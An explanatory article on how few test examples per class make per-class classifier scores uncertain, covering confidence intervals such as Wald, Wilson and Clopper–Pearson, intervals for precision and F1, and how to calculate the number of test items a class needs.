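# Minimum sample sizes per class in classifier benchmarks with many categories

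## What a per-class score measures and why few examples make it uncertain

A classifier is a program that puts each item into one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. A content-moderation classifier, for instance, may sort posts into spam, threats and posts that break no rule. Evaluators run the classifier on a test set, a collection of items that people have already labelled with their correct classes, and count how often it agrees with the labels. A benchmark is a test set with a fixed scoring rule, so that researchers can compare different classifiers on it. Benchmark results often include a score for each class as well as one for the whole test set, and a reader who cares mainly about threats will look at the score for threats. That score may be based on very few items. If a test set has 600 items spread across 20 categories, some categories may have only ten, and a score out of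 ten depends heavily on luck.

### Scores from a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts test items by true class and by the class the classifier assigned. This invented example has 100 posts in three classes.

| True class | Put in "acceptable" | Put in "spam" | Put in "threat" | Class count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 54 | 4 | 2 | 60 |
| Spam | 3 | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| Threat | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
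| All posts | 59 | 32 | 9 | 100 |

Per-class recall is the share of items truly in a class that the classifier puts there, so it is calculated from a row of the table. The classifier found 7 of the 10 threats, a recall of 70%, and its recall is 90% for each of the other two classes. Per-class precision is calculated from a column and is the share of items put in a class that belong there. Of the 9 posts that the classifier put in "threat", 7 were threats, a precision of 78%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is 74% for threats.

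"Per-class accuracy" normally means recall, but some authors use it to mean the share of all test items that the classifier correctly places inside or outside the class. By that definition, the classifier is 95% accurate on threats because it handles 7 threats and 88 other posts correctly, even though it misses three threats in ten. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, warn about a related measure, specificity, which is the share of items outside a class that the classifier keeps out of it. In their problem with five types of cell, random guessing gives specificities between 0.77 and 0.85 but a recall of only about 0.20.

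Scores are commonly averaged over classes in two ways. The macro average is the plain mean of the per-class scores, here (90 + 90 + 70) / 3 = 83.3% for recall. The micro average scores all items together and comes to 88%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that the micro average equals overall accuracy when every item has exactly one label. Threats make up a tenth of the posts, so they carry a tenth of the weight in the micro average, but they carry a third in the macro average.

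Unlike precision, recall does not depend on how common the class is. If threats made up 1% of posts instead of 10%, and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, recall would stay at 70% but precision would drop to about 24%, because false alarms from the many harmless posts would outnumber the real threats. In one scenario that Baygin and colleagues constructed, precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 as the share of positive items fell from one half to one in a thousand. A test set with an artificial mix of classes can therefore give a usable recall for each class, but its precision figures apply only to that mix.

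### The test items and the population they stand for

Most readers want a per-class score so they can judge how the classifier will perform on items outside the test set. A moderation team wants to know what share of next month's threats the classifier will catch, and the 70% from the ten threats in the test set is an estimate of that share. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the true value as the one an evaluator would obtain from an infinite sample of labelled items. A classifier with a recall of 90% in one random sample may have a true recall above 90% or well below it. In an informal search of peer-reviewed psychology articles that used large language models and reported scores of this kind, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

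Sometimes the target is accuracy on the test items themselves. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the examples of reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection such as an item bank. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same post and gets nine of ten threats right, its accuracy on those ten threats is exactly 90%, with no sampling error. When the target is instead accuracy on the wider population that the items represent, the choice of items is a source of error, because another ten threats might have been easier or harder. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first target benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

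The difference shows up when a model's answers vary from run to run and evaluators test it several times on each item. Ye cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues (2026) that, on code-writing tests, an interval pooling all runs of all problems was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. Pooling treats every run as a fresh draw. For the fixed problems, this wrongly counts differences in difficulty between problems as noise, even though a repeat of the test would use the same problems. For new problems, it wrongly counts several runs of one problem as several problems. Similarly, running a classifier five times on a class of ten posts gives 50 outcomes from only ten posts.

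Per-class claims are normally about a population. Almost all readers would take "The classifier catches 90% of threats" to be about threats in general, or at least threats on a particular platform, even if the test set contained only ten. To support such a claim, the test items of the class should be a random sample from that population, or close to one. If all ten threats came from a single forum, the score may be off for that reason too, and a calculation based on the number of items will not reveal it.

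### The standard error

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the true value when the only source of error is the luck of which items entered the test. Its formula takes a few steps. Let p be the true recall of a class, and give each test item of that class a 1 if the classifier gets it right and a 0 if not. The average of this number over the population is p. Its variance, meaning the average squared distance from p, is

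p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

With n independent items, the variances add up to np(1 − p) for the number of correct answers. The score is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Since nobody knows p, evaluators put the observed score in its place.

Here n is the denominator of the score, and Beleites and colleagues stress that it differs from one measure to the next within the same test. Overall accuracy is computed over all test items, but recall is computed only over the items that truly belong to the class, so its n is the class count, written n_k for class k. In an example from Anglin, 300 of the 2,000 texts in a test set express the idea that the researchers are looking for. Recall is computed from those 300 alone, so the other 1,700 texts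 don't reduce its uncertainty.

For precision, n is the number of items the classifier assigns to the class, which evaluators learn only after running it. F1 is not a simple proportion and has no such n, so evaluators usually estimate its uncertainty by resampling the test set.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of n. It also depends on the recall: with ten items, the standard error is 15.8 percentage points at a recall of 50% and 9.5 points at 90%.

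### Confidence interval, coverage and power

A confidence interval is a range computed from the test data. If the test were repeated on many new samples, a stated share of the ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true value. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 108 correct out of 120, it goes from 84.6% to 95.4%. For nine correct out of ten, it goes from 71% to 109%. Because a score can't exceed 100%, small classes need better formulas, such as the Wilson interval.

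Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a method's interval contains the true value. To measure it, statisticians fix a true recall, simulate thousands of test sets, compute an interval from each and count how many intervals contain the true recall. The coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be lower than 95%, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that this happens with the simplest interval on small test sets.

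Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Suppose a team will accept that recall exceeds 70% only if the classifier gets all ten items of a class right. A classifier with a true recall of exactly 70% passes 2.8% of the time, so the team will seldom accept a classifier it should reject. But a classifier with a true recall of 90% passes only 35% of the time, so the test's power to detect that 20-point difference is 35%.

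### A benchmark of 600 items in 20 categories

Suppose a benchmark for a content-moderation classifier has 600 items in 20 categories of very unequal size, and the classifier scores 90% in each category.

| Items in the class | Number of classes | Standard error at 90% | Change in score from one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 40 | 4 | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 6 | 6.7 points | 5 points |
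| 10 | 8 | 9.5 points | 10 points |
| All 600 | 20 | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

The overall score of 90% has a standard error of 1.2 points. A 90% score in a class of ten items has a standard error of 9.5 points, nearly eight times as large, and eight of the 20 classes are that size. If the scores stayed at 90%, doubling the benchmark by adding 600 items to the two largest classes would reduce the overall standard error to 0.9 points, but the standard error for each ten-item class would still be 9.5 points.

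Recall for a class with ten test examples can only change in steps of ten percentage points. If the true recall is 90%, the classifier will score 100% in about 35% of samples, 90% in 39%, 80% in 19%, and 70% or less in 7%. Scores of 80% for one such class and 100% for another are therefore little evidence that the classifier handles them differently. These steps matter even in larger tests. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a paper on classifying autism from brain scans, discusses a test of 60 people, where a score of 95.0% means 57 correct and one more mistake would lower it to 93.3%.

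### Class counts in published work

Real benchmarks also have classes of ten or fewer examples. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing language models, had about 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues described it, and some categories had fewer than 3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the total as 338 since a revision in June 2026. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has 200 undergraduate problems in 11 subjects, with 33 problems in each of the two largest and 3 each in graph theory and operations research. The categories in both benchmarks are mathematical subjects rather than labels that a classifier assigns, but the share of correct answers in a subject has the same standard error formula as recall. With three problems, the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

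Cost is one reason benchmarks have so few examples per class. CUAD, a dataset for reviewing contracts, has 510 contracts of 25 types, about 20 per type on average. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost around $2 million to produce, with law students annotating the contracts and experienced attorneys reviewing the annotations.

In medicine, patients with a given condition may be hard to find. Gupta, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Voice disorders classification using machine learning*, reviewed 80 articles on programs that tell several voice disorders apart and concluded that the studies typically had 25 or fewer test samples per class. They inferred this from the average test set of around 100 samples and the more than half of articles that used four or more classes, rather than counting the samples in each class. The estimate is rough because test sets varied enormously in size,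 but it is more likely to be too high than too low. A few very large test sets probably raise the average, and half of the articles had markedly unequal classes, so the rarest disorders would have fewer than 25 samples even in a test set of 100. Beleites and colleagues (2013) gave a similar range for the spectroscopy of biological samples, typically 5 to 25 independent cases per class.

Evaluators also create small classes when they sample from a larger dataset. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, drew 1,000 examples from the test portion of CLINC150, a dataset of customer requests with 150 intents, which gave six or seven examples per intent. That is enough for the study's comparisons of overall accuracy, but far too few to judge performance on any one intent. Two other datasets in the study have classes with no test items. TREC, a set of 500 test questions sorted by the type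 of answer they call for, has 8 such classes out of 50, and MASSIVE, another dataset of user intents, has 1 out of 60. Joy counts an empty class as zero in the macro average of F1, so even a perfect classifier would score only 84% on TREC.

Datasets of natural species can have more than a thousand classes, most with very few examples. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, found that the median class had three evaluation examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a dataset of plant photographs, and two in iNaturalist-2018, as they had split the data. Fewer than 30 examples were available for 83% of classes in Pl@ntNet-300K and 97% in iNaturalist-2018. They studied prediction sets, short lists of labels that should include the correct one, and wanted to improve results for the class whose lists most often omit it. When they reduced the number of evaluation examples per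 class in ImageNet, a large image dataset, they could not demonstrate an improvement with fewer than about 35 per class, even for a method that had access to the correct labels. That threshold comes from one dataset and one measure, and it does not apply directly to recall.

Papers differ in how much of this uncertainty they report. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of data-center hardware in 24 classes, lists each class's image count next to its recall and 95% interval. For hard drives, it reports a recall of 86.6% on 447 images, with an interval from 83.1% to 89.4%. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), which is about language models that grade other models' output, omits the per-category intervals for its held-out test set, on the grounds that about 340 examples spread over several categories are too few to make them reliable.

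## Putting a confidence interval on one class

Statisticians call the simplest confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, the Wald interval. If a classifier gets x of a class's n test items right, its observed recall is p̂ = x/n, and the 95% Wald interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96.

The formula assumes that scores from repeated samples follow a bell curve, and it estimates the curve's width from the observed score. This estimate fails when the score is perfect. For ten correct out of ten, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a classifier with a true recall of 80% would get all ten items right about 11% of the time, so ten correct answers can't show that the true recall is 100%.

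Perfect scores are common in small classes. With ten items and a true recall of 90%, a classifier gets a perfect score in 35% of samples, and the Wald interval misses the true recall in every one of them. The nominal 95% interval then has only 65% coverage.

Adding items does not always bring the coverage of the 95% Wald interval closer to 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its exact coverage and found that it jumps up and down as the sample grows. If the true error rate is 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 items but 91.9% with 40. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2% at a true error rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. These jumps happen because the number of correct answers is always a whole number. A tiny change in the true error rate can push it outside the interval for one possible score, and coverage then falls by the whole probability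 of that score.

Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of right and wrong answers are both at least 5 or, in stricter versions, 10. Brown and colleagues showed that neither version is safe. With 40 items and a true value of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but a 95% interval has coverage of only 91.9%. However large the test set, some true values that satisfy the rule of 5 give coverage of about 87.5%, and some that satisfy the rule of 10 give about 92.6%. Evaluators also can't check the rule, because the expected numbers depend on the true value, which they don't know.

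### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. It keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate value of the true recall. A candidate p belongs in the interval if the observed score lies within z of its standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives a quadratic inequality,

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0,

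and the limits of the interval are the two roots of the quadratic:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For nine correct out of ten, the centre is (0.9 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.789 and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.009 + 0.0096)/1.384 = 0.193, so the interval goes from 60% to 98%. The centre is lower than the score because the formula shifts it towards 50%, as if the evaluator had added about four imaginary items and the classifier had got half of them right. With 120 real items, the shift is small.

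For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 72% for ten out of ten. If true recall is 72%, the standard error with ten items is 14 points, so a score of 100% is 28 points, or 1.96 standard errors, above it. If true recall is lower, a perfect score is more than 1.96 standard errors above it.

The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut to nearly the same result. Evaluators add two correct and two wrong answers to the real ones and apply the Wald formula to the new totals. The calculation is easy to remember, but for ten correct answers out of ten it gives an interval of 67% to 104%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, also found that this interval is longer on average than the other alternatives to Wald that they compared.

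### Clopper–Pearson and the Beta posterior

The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the bell curve and uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit, L, is the true recall at which a classifier would have a 2.5% chance of getting x or more items right. Its upper limit, U, is the true recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting x or fewer right. In symbols, with C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i items out of n:

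Σ C(n, i) Lⁱ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing from i = x to n,

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing from i = 0 to x.

For ten out of ten, the first equation reduces to L¹⁰ = 0.025, so the lower limit is 69%. The upper limit is 100%. For other scores, software calculates the limits from the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

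This interval contains the true recall at least 95% of the time, whatever the true recall is. The lower limit can exceed the true recall only if the classifier scores so high that it had at most a 2.5% chance of doing that well. The same reasoning applies to low scores and the upper limit, so the interval misses the true recall at most 5% of the time.

Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a distribution that describes what they believe about the recall before the test. A common choice treats all values from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Multiplying this prior by the probability of the observed result, which is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, gives the posterior distribution Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The range between its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles is a 95% credible interval, meaning that, given the prior, the true recall has a 95% probability of lying inside it. A confidence interval from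 a single test can't be interpreted this way. The Jeffreys interval uses a slightly different prior, which gives the posterior Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½).

This table applies the four methods to a score of 90% at each class count in the 600-item benchmark, and to a perfect score in one of its smallest classes.

| Correct answers | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
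| 9 of 10 | 71 to 109% | 60 to 98% | 55 to 99.7% | 59 to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 77 to 103% | 70 to 97% | 68 to 99% | 70 to 97% |
| 36 of 40 | 81 to 99% | 77 to 96% | 76 to 97% | 77 to 96% |
| 108 of 120 | 85 to 95% | 83 to 94% | 83 to 95% | 83 to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100 to 100% | 72 to 100% | 69 to 100% | 72 to 99.8% |

The Wilson and Beta intervals are almost identical. For 40 items or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys. For more than 40, they find that Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull perform similarly, and recommend Agresti–Coull for its simplicity.

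The number of test examples in the class matters much more than the choice of formula. If a classifier detects nine of ten threats in the test set, that result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 2% to 40%.

### Coverage in simulations

A class with n test items has only n + 1 possible scores, so no ordinary method covers the true value exactly 95% of the time. With ten items and a true recall of 90%, the Wilson interval contains 90% when the classifier gets eight, nine or ten items right, which happens in 93.0% of samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval also contains 90% when seven are right, which raises coverage to 98.7%.

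Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with independent items. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 test sets. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. At 100 items, the 95% Wald interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage was worse in smaller tests. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the stated level at every size.

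The Beta interval had an advantage in the main experiment, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. This guarantees that a credible interval has the right average coverage. When they tried other distributions, the Beta intervals were too wide in small samples, though the problem faded as items were added. The Wilson interval assumes no prior, so its good average coverage in the main experiment is stronger evidence in its favour.

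An average over all accuracies from 0% to 100% also obscures how the intervals perform at high accuracies, which matter most to evaluators of good classifiers. Anglin fixed the true value at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% and varied the number of items from 10 to 250. With ten items and a true value of 95%, the Wald interval contained the true value only 40% of the time, because such a classifier gets all ten right in 60% of samples and the interval then has zero width. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95%. Its lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 items and a true value of 95%, where the interval for nine correct answers ends at 94.9%, just below the true value. Agresti–Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%, and Clopper–Pearson coverage was almost always at least 95%.

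Anglin also tested the percentile bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error. Evaluators draw a new test set of the same size from the real one, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. They calculate the score, repeat both steps a thousand times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method has the same weakness as the Wald interval, because if the classifier got all ten items right, every resampled set also has a perfect score. With ten items and a true value of 95%, its coverage was 38%.

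Both studies generated right and wrong answers from a simple probability model. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) instead started from the outputs of real classifiers. They used 19 models on each of 12 medical imaging tasks with two to six classes. For each of the 228 combinations, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs and treated it as the true population. They then drew 10,000 synthetic test sets of each size, from 10 to 250 images, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the known true score. For some measures, they used test sets of up to 5,000 images, with fewer repetitions.

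With ten images, the Wilson interval for overall accuracy had a median coverage close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for the BCa bootstrap, which corrects for bias and skewness. Above about 25 images, the differences were too small to matter. Both bootstrap figures are much higher than Anglin's 38%, probably because they are medians over models of varying accuracy, while Anglin's is for a true value of 95%, where the bootstrap does worst.

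The intervals had good coverage but were too wide to be informative. At ten images, the median width was about 50 percentage points. André and colleagues found that narrowing it to 10 points typically takes about 250 images for classification and about 50 images for segmentation, where a model outlines a structure in the image. They attribute the difference to the amount of information in each image's result. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, while a segmentation score reflects thousands of pixels.

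The study also compared overall accuracy with balanced accuracy, which is the macro average of recall. With the percentile bootstrap, confidence intervals for accuracy reached 94% coverage at about 50 images, but balanced accuracy needed about three times as many because each class's recall is computed only from that class's images, and a rare class may have two or three of them in a test set of 50. The factor of three comes from tasks with at most six classes and may well be larger for a benchmark with 20.

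Coverage was unusually low for some combinations of task and model, most of which involved imbalanced datasets. With test sets of 50 images, all of the low-coverage cases for accuracy and 18 of the 23 for balanced accuracy involved imbalanced datasets. André and colleagues warn that none of the methods they tested can fix this problem. For a benchmark in which eight of 20 classes have ten items each, this is a reason to distrust a bootstrap interval around the macro average, though a Wilson interval for each class remains usable.

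### Wilson or Clopper–Pearson

The Wilson interval is designed for 95% coverage on average over the possible true values, but its coverage is below 95% for some of them. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage for all of them but is wider. For nine out of ten, it is 44 points wide, compared with 39 for Wilson. For 108 out of 120, the widths are 11.5 and 10.9 points.

Opinions differ on whether the guarantee justifies the wider interval. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, quote Brown and colleagues, who call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative", and Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson. Anglin considers the extra width modest and both Clopper–Pearson and Wilson reasonable.

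Which interval to use depends on its purpose. In a table of per-class results, readers want to know roughly where each true recall lies, and the Wilson interval gives them a narrower range with about the right coverage on average. An interval that is too wide also misleads them by making the evidence look weaker than it is.

Clopper–Pearson is the right choice, however, for anyone who has promised a maximum error rate, as in certification. Suppose a regulator will approve a classifier only if the lower limit of its 95% interval for recall on threats exceeds 70%. A classifier that gets ten out of ten passes with Wilson, at 72%, and fails with Clopper–Pearson, at 69%. A 95% interval should leave at most a 2.5% chance of error on each side, but a classifier with a true recall of exactly 70% gets ten out of ten 2.8% of the time. With Wilson, the regulator would therefore approve such a classifier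 slightly more often than intended. The excess is larger if the floor is just below 59.6%, the Wilson lower limit for nine out of ten. A classifier whose true recall equals that floor would score nine or ten, and pass, in 4.4% of samples.

A regulator who cares only about the lower limit can put the whole 5% risk on that side, as long as the rule is fixed before the test. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is the 5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1). For ten correct out of ten, it is 74%, so the classifier would pass. Both methods assume independent items and correct labels, and the stated risk applies to each class separately, not to all 20 together.

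### Precision

A benchmark's designers can choose the denominator of recall, but the denominator of precision depends on the classifier. In the example with 100 posts, the classifier put nine posts in "threat", seven of them correctly. Given those nine, evaluators can apply the Wilson formula with x = 7 and n = 9, which gives an interval of 45% to 94%. Another classifier tested on the same posts might flag 20, which would narrow the interval, or three, which would widen it. If it flags none, its precision is undefined.

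In a benchmark with many classes, false alarms can also greatly reduce a small class's precision. Suppose a classifier finds nine of the ten items in one of the 600-item benchmark's smallest classes, but wrongly adds about six (1%) of the other 590 items. Its precision is 9/15, or 60%, with a Wilson interval from 36% to 80%. A few more or fewer false alarms among those 590 items would change the precision considerably.

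The Wilson formula for precision also assumes that the whole test set is a random sample. If the designers fixed the number of items in each class, that choice partly determines the mix of true and false positives, and the interval is only approximate.

### F1

F1 is harder still. In terms of true positives (TP, items correctly put in the class), false positives (FP, items wrongly put there) and false negatives (FN, items of the class that the classifier missed), it is

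F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

Each true positive counts twice, so the binomial formulas don't apply directly. Anglin proposes a modified bootstrap that borrows the idea behind the Agresti–Coull interval. For the threat class in the 100-post example, the steps are:

1. Sort all 100 posts into true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives (posts correctly kept out of the class). The counts are 7, 2, 3 and 88.
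2. Add one imaginary post to each group, giving 8, 3, 4 and 89, or 104 in total.
3. Draw 104 posts at random from these, with replacement, and calculate F1.
4. Repeat the draw many times. Anglin used 2,000 repetitions.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the F1 values as the limits.

With the imaginary posts added, resamples of a perfect result can still contain errors. The same method works for recall, with one imaginary correct answer and one wrong one. For ten correct answers out of ten, it gives an interval of 75% to 100%, while the ordinary bootstrap gives 100% to 100%. Adding two of each overcorrects, because the upper limit is often too low when the true value is high.

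Anglin tested the method for F1 on simulated test sets of 30 to 500 items, with 10% of the items in the class of interest and true precision and recall each varying from 50% to 95%. The simulation generated 1,000 test sets for each combination. The ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 items, and its coverage was often still below 95% with 100 to 300. With the imaginary items added, coverage was almost always about 95%. A test set of 30 items contains only about three from the class, so an interval with good coverage may still be too wide to be useful.

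There are also formulas for F1. The delta method approximates F1 by a straight line near the observed value and gives a standard error of

√(F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)/(2TP + FP + FN)).

The threat class has an F1 of 74%, and 1.96 standard errors either side gives an interval of 51% to 96%. This is a Wald interval, so it has zero width when F1 is 100%.

Lam and colleagues avoid that problem by working with a related measure called F*, the share of true positives among all items that belong to the class or that the classifier puts there:

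F* = TP/(TP + FP + FN).

F* is an ordinary proportion, unlike F1, and F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*), so evaluators can calculate a Wilson interval for F* and convert both limits to F1. For threats, F* is 7/12, and its Wilson interval of 32% to 81% converts to 48% to 89% for F1. Lam and colleagues call this the indirect method. Their direct method applies Wilson's reasoning to F1 itself, which requires solving a fourth-degree equation.

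They compared these methods on a million simulated test sets for each of 18 conditions. Each test set had 25 to 5,000 items. With 25 items, half of them in the class, and true precision and recall of 80%, the Wald interval covered the true F1 90.5% of the time and a converted Clopper–Pearson interval covered it 97.6% of the time. The direct and indirect Wilson intervals covered it 94.9% and 95.2% of the time. The class made up at least half of the items in every condition, so the results are weak evidence about a class with ten items among 600.

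A Bayesian interval is another option and takes only a few lines of code. Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts and use the totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several shares that sum to 1. They draw thousands of sets of shares from it, calculate F1 for each set, and take the middle 95% of the F1 values as the interval. In their simulations, the interval's coverage stayed close to the stated level, while the ordinary bootstrap's coverage fell below it. As in their experiment on accuracy, they drew the true values from the same distribution as the prior, which favours the Bayesian method.

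## Calculating how many examples a class needs

The number of test examples a class needs depends on what the evaluators want to claim about it. If they claim that the classifier catches about 90% of threats, they are giving an estimate, and readers will want to know its margin of error. This may take 62 items or 196, depending on the margin. If they claim that the classifier catches more than 80% of threats, they only have to show that recall is above 80%, and a perfect score on 14 items is enough.

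### Planning for a margin of error

Evaluators can set the half-width of the 95% Wald interval, with z = 1.96 as before, equal to the desired margin d:

z√(p(1 − p)/n) = d, and therefore n = z²p(1 − p)/d².

For a recall of 90% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09/0.01 = 34.6, so the class needs 35 items. For a margin of 5 points, it needs 139, about four times as many.

The formula requires a guess at the recall before the test. Evaluators who have no estimate can enter 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. At 95% confidence, they then need 97 items for a margin of 10 points and 385 for a margin of 5. *confidence-planner* (2023), a free software package for these calculations, gives 271 items for a margin of 5 points at 90% confidence, which is the cautious answer based on a recall of 50%. With an expected recall of 90%, the same formula gives 98.

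The formula is misleading at small n because it assumes a symmetric interval. Suppose a classifier gets 32 of 35 items right, a score of 91%. The Wilson interval goes from 78% to 97%. It is about as wide as planned but extends only 6 points above the score and 14 below it, so the true accuracy could be further below the score than the planned 10 points. According to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, a symmetric interval is reliable only if the expected number of errors is at least 10. At a recall of 90% this takes 100 items, and a class of 35 would be expected to have only three or four errors.

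A small change to the formula fixes the lower side. The lower Wilson limit is the recall that lies z of its own standard errors below the score. If it is to be d below the score, then p̂ − d takes the place of p:

n = z²(p̂ − d)(1 − p̂ + d)/d².

| Expected score | 10 points, simple formula | 10 points below, Wilson | 5 points, simple formula | 5 points below, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 93 | 385 | 381 |
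| 80% | 62 | 81 | 246 | 289 |
| 90% | 35 | 62 | 139 | 196 |
| 95% | 19 | 49 | 73 | 139 |

The two formulas nearly agree at 50%, but at 95% the simple one gives less than half the necessary number for a 10-point margin.

Calculating the Wilson interval for a few plausible scores is still worthwhile. With 62 items, 56 correct answers give an interval of 80.5% to 95.5%, whose lower limit is just under 10 points below the score. If the classifier does slightly worse than expected and gets 53 right, the lower limit is 11 points below the score. Evaluators who can't accept an 11-point gap should base the sample size on a lower recall than they expect.

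### How many cells a cell classifier needs

Beleites and colleagues calculated sample sizes for a program that identifies five types of cell from the way they scatter laser light. With about 20 training cells per type, the program already recognized around 90% of white blood cells, but confirming this was harder. If it got 90 of 100 white blood cells right, the 95% interval would run from 83% to 94%. For a type of cell that is fairly easy to recognize, they considered the lower end "quite bad" and the upper end "really good", so even 100 test cells would not show whether the program was useful.

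A Bayesian interval no more than 10 points wide requires 141 test cells at a score of 90%, and the simple formula gives almost the same number. At a score of 89%, the number rises to 153. An interval 5 points wide would require hundreds.

"Sample size planning for classification models" generally recommends testing a good but imperfect classifier on at least 75 to 100 cases per class. This is a practical judgement, and the 75 isn't calculated from a particular margin of error. With 68 of 75 correct, the Wilson interval for recall runs from 82% to 95%. The paper also suggests using the results of such a test to plan the next one, which helps when the recall would otherwise have to be guessed.

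Smaller tests can also mislead developers who are still training a classifier. Beleites and colleagues drew sets of up to 25 cells per type and tracked how recall changed as they added training cells. They used cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly hold back part of the data for testing and train on the rest. For the harder cell types, the noise from testing on so few cells often hid how recall was actually improving. In one simulated run, the classifier recognized all six red blood cells, but the interval for its recall extended down to 65%.

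### Showing that recall exceeds a floor

Suppose evaluators will accept that recall exceeds a floor f only if the classifier gets all n items of the class right. A classifier with a true recall of exactly f passes with probability fⁿ, and a worse one passes less often. To keep the risk of accepting such a classifier at 5% or less, the evaluators need

fⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(f).

Both logarithms are negative, so their ratio is positive. For a floor of 90%, the ratio is 2.996/0.105 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29 items.

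This calculation can be approximated by the rule of three. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(f) is close to −(1 − f) when f is near 1, n is roughly 3 divided by the error rate that the floor permits. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) uses the rule to get an upper limit on the error rate from the number of tests. After 300 independent tests without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is 1% or less. For 90% confidence, the paper replaces the 3 with a 2, which is slightly too low because ln(0.1) is about −2.3.

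| Floor | Items, all correct | Rule of three | A classifier with 97% recall passes | A classifier with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 15 | 65% of the time | 87% of the time |
| 90% | 29 | 30 | 41% | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 60 | 17% | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 300 | under 0.1% | 5% |

Beleites and colleagues calculate that a floor of 95% requires 58 error-free cases, one fewer than the table lists. The difference arises because their Bayesian interval uses a uniform prior, which has the same effect as one extra correct answer when the score is perfect.

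In the 600-item benchmark, a perfect score shows that recall exceeds 74% in a class of ten items, 86% in a class of 20, 92.7% in a class of 40 and 97.5% in a class of 120. No result in any of the eight smallest classes can show that recall is at least 80%.
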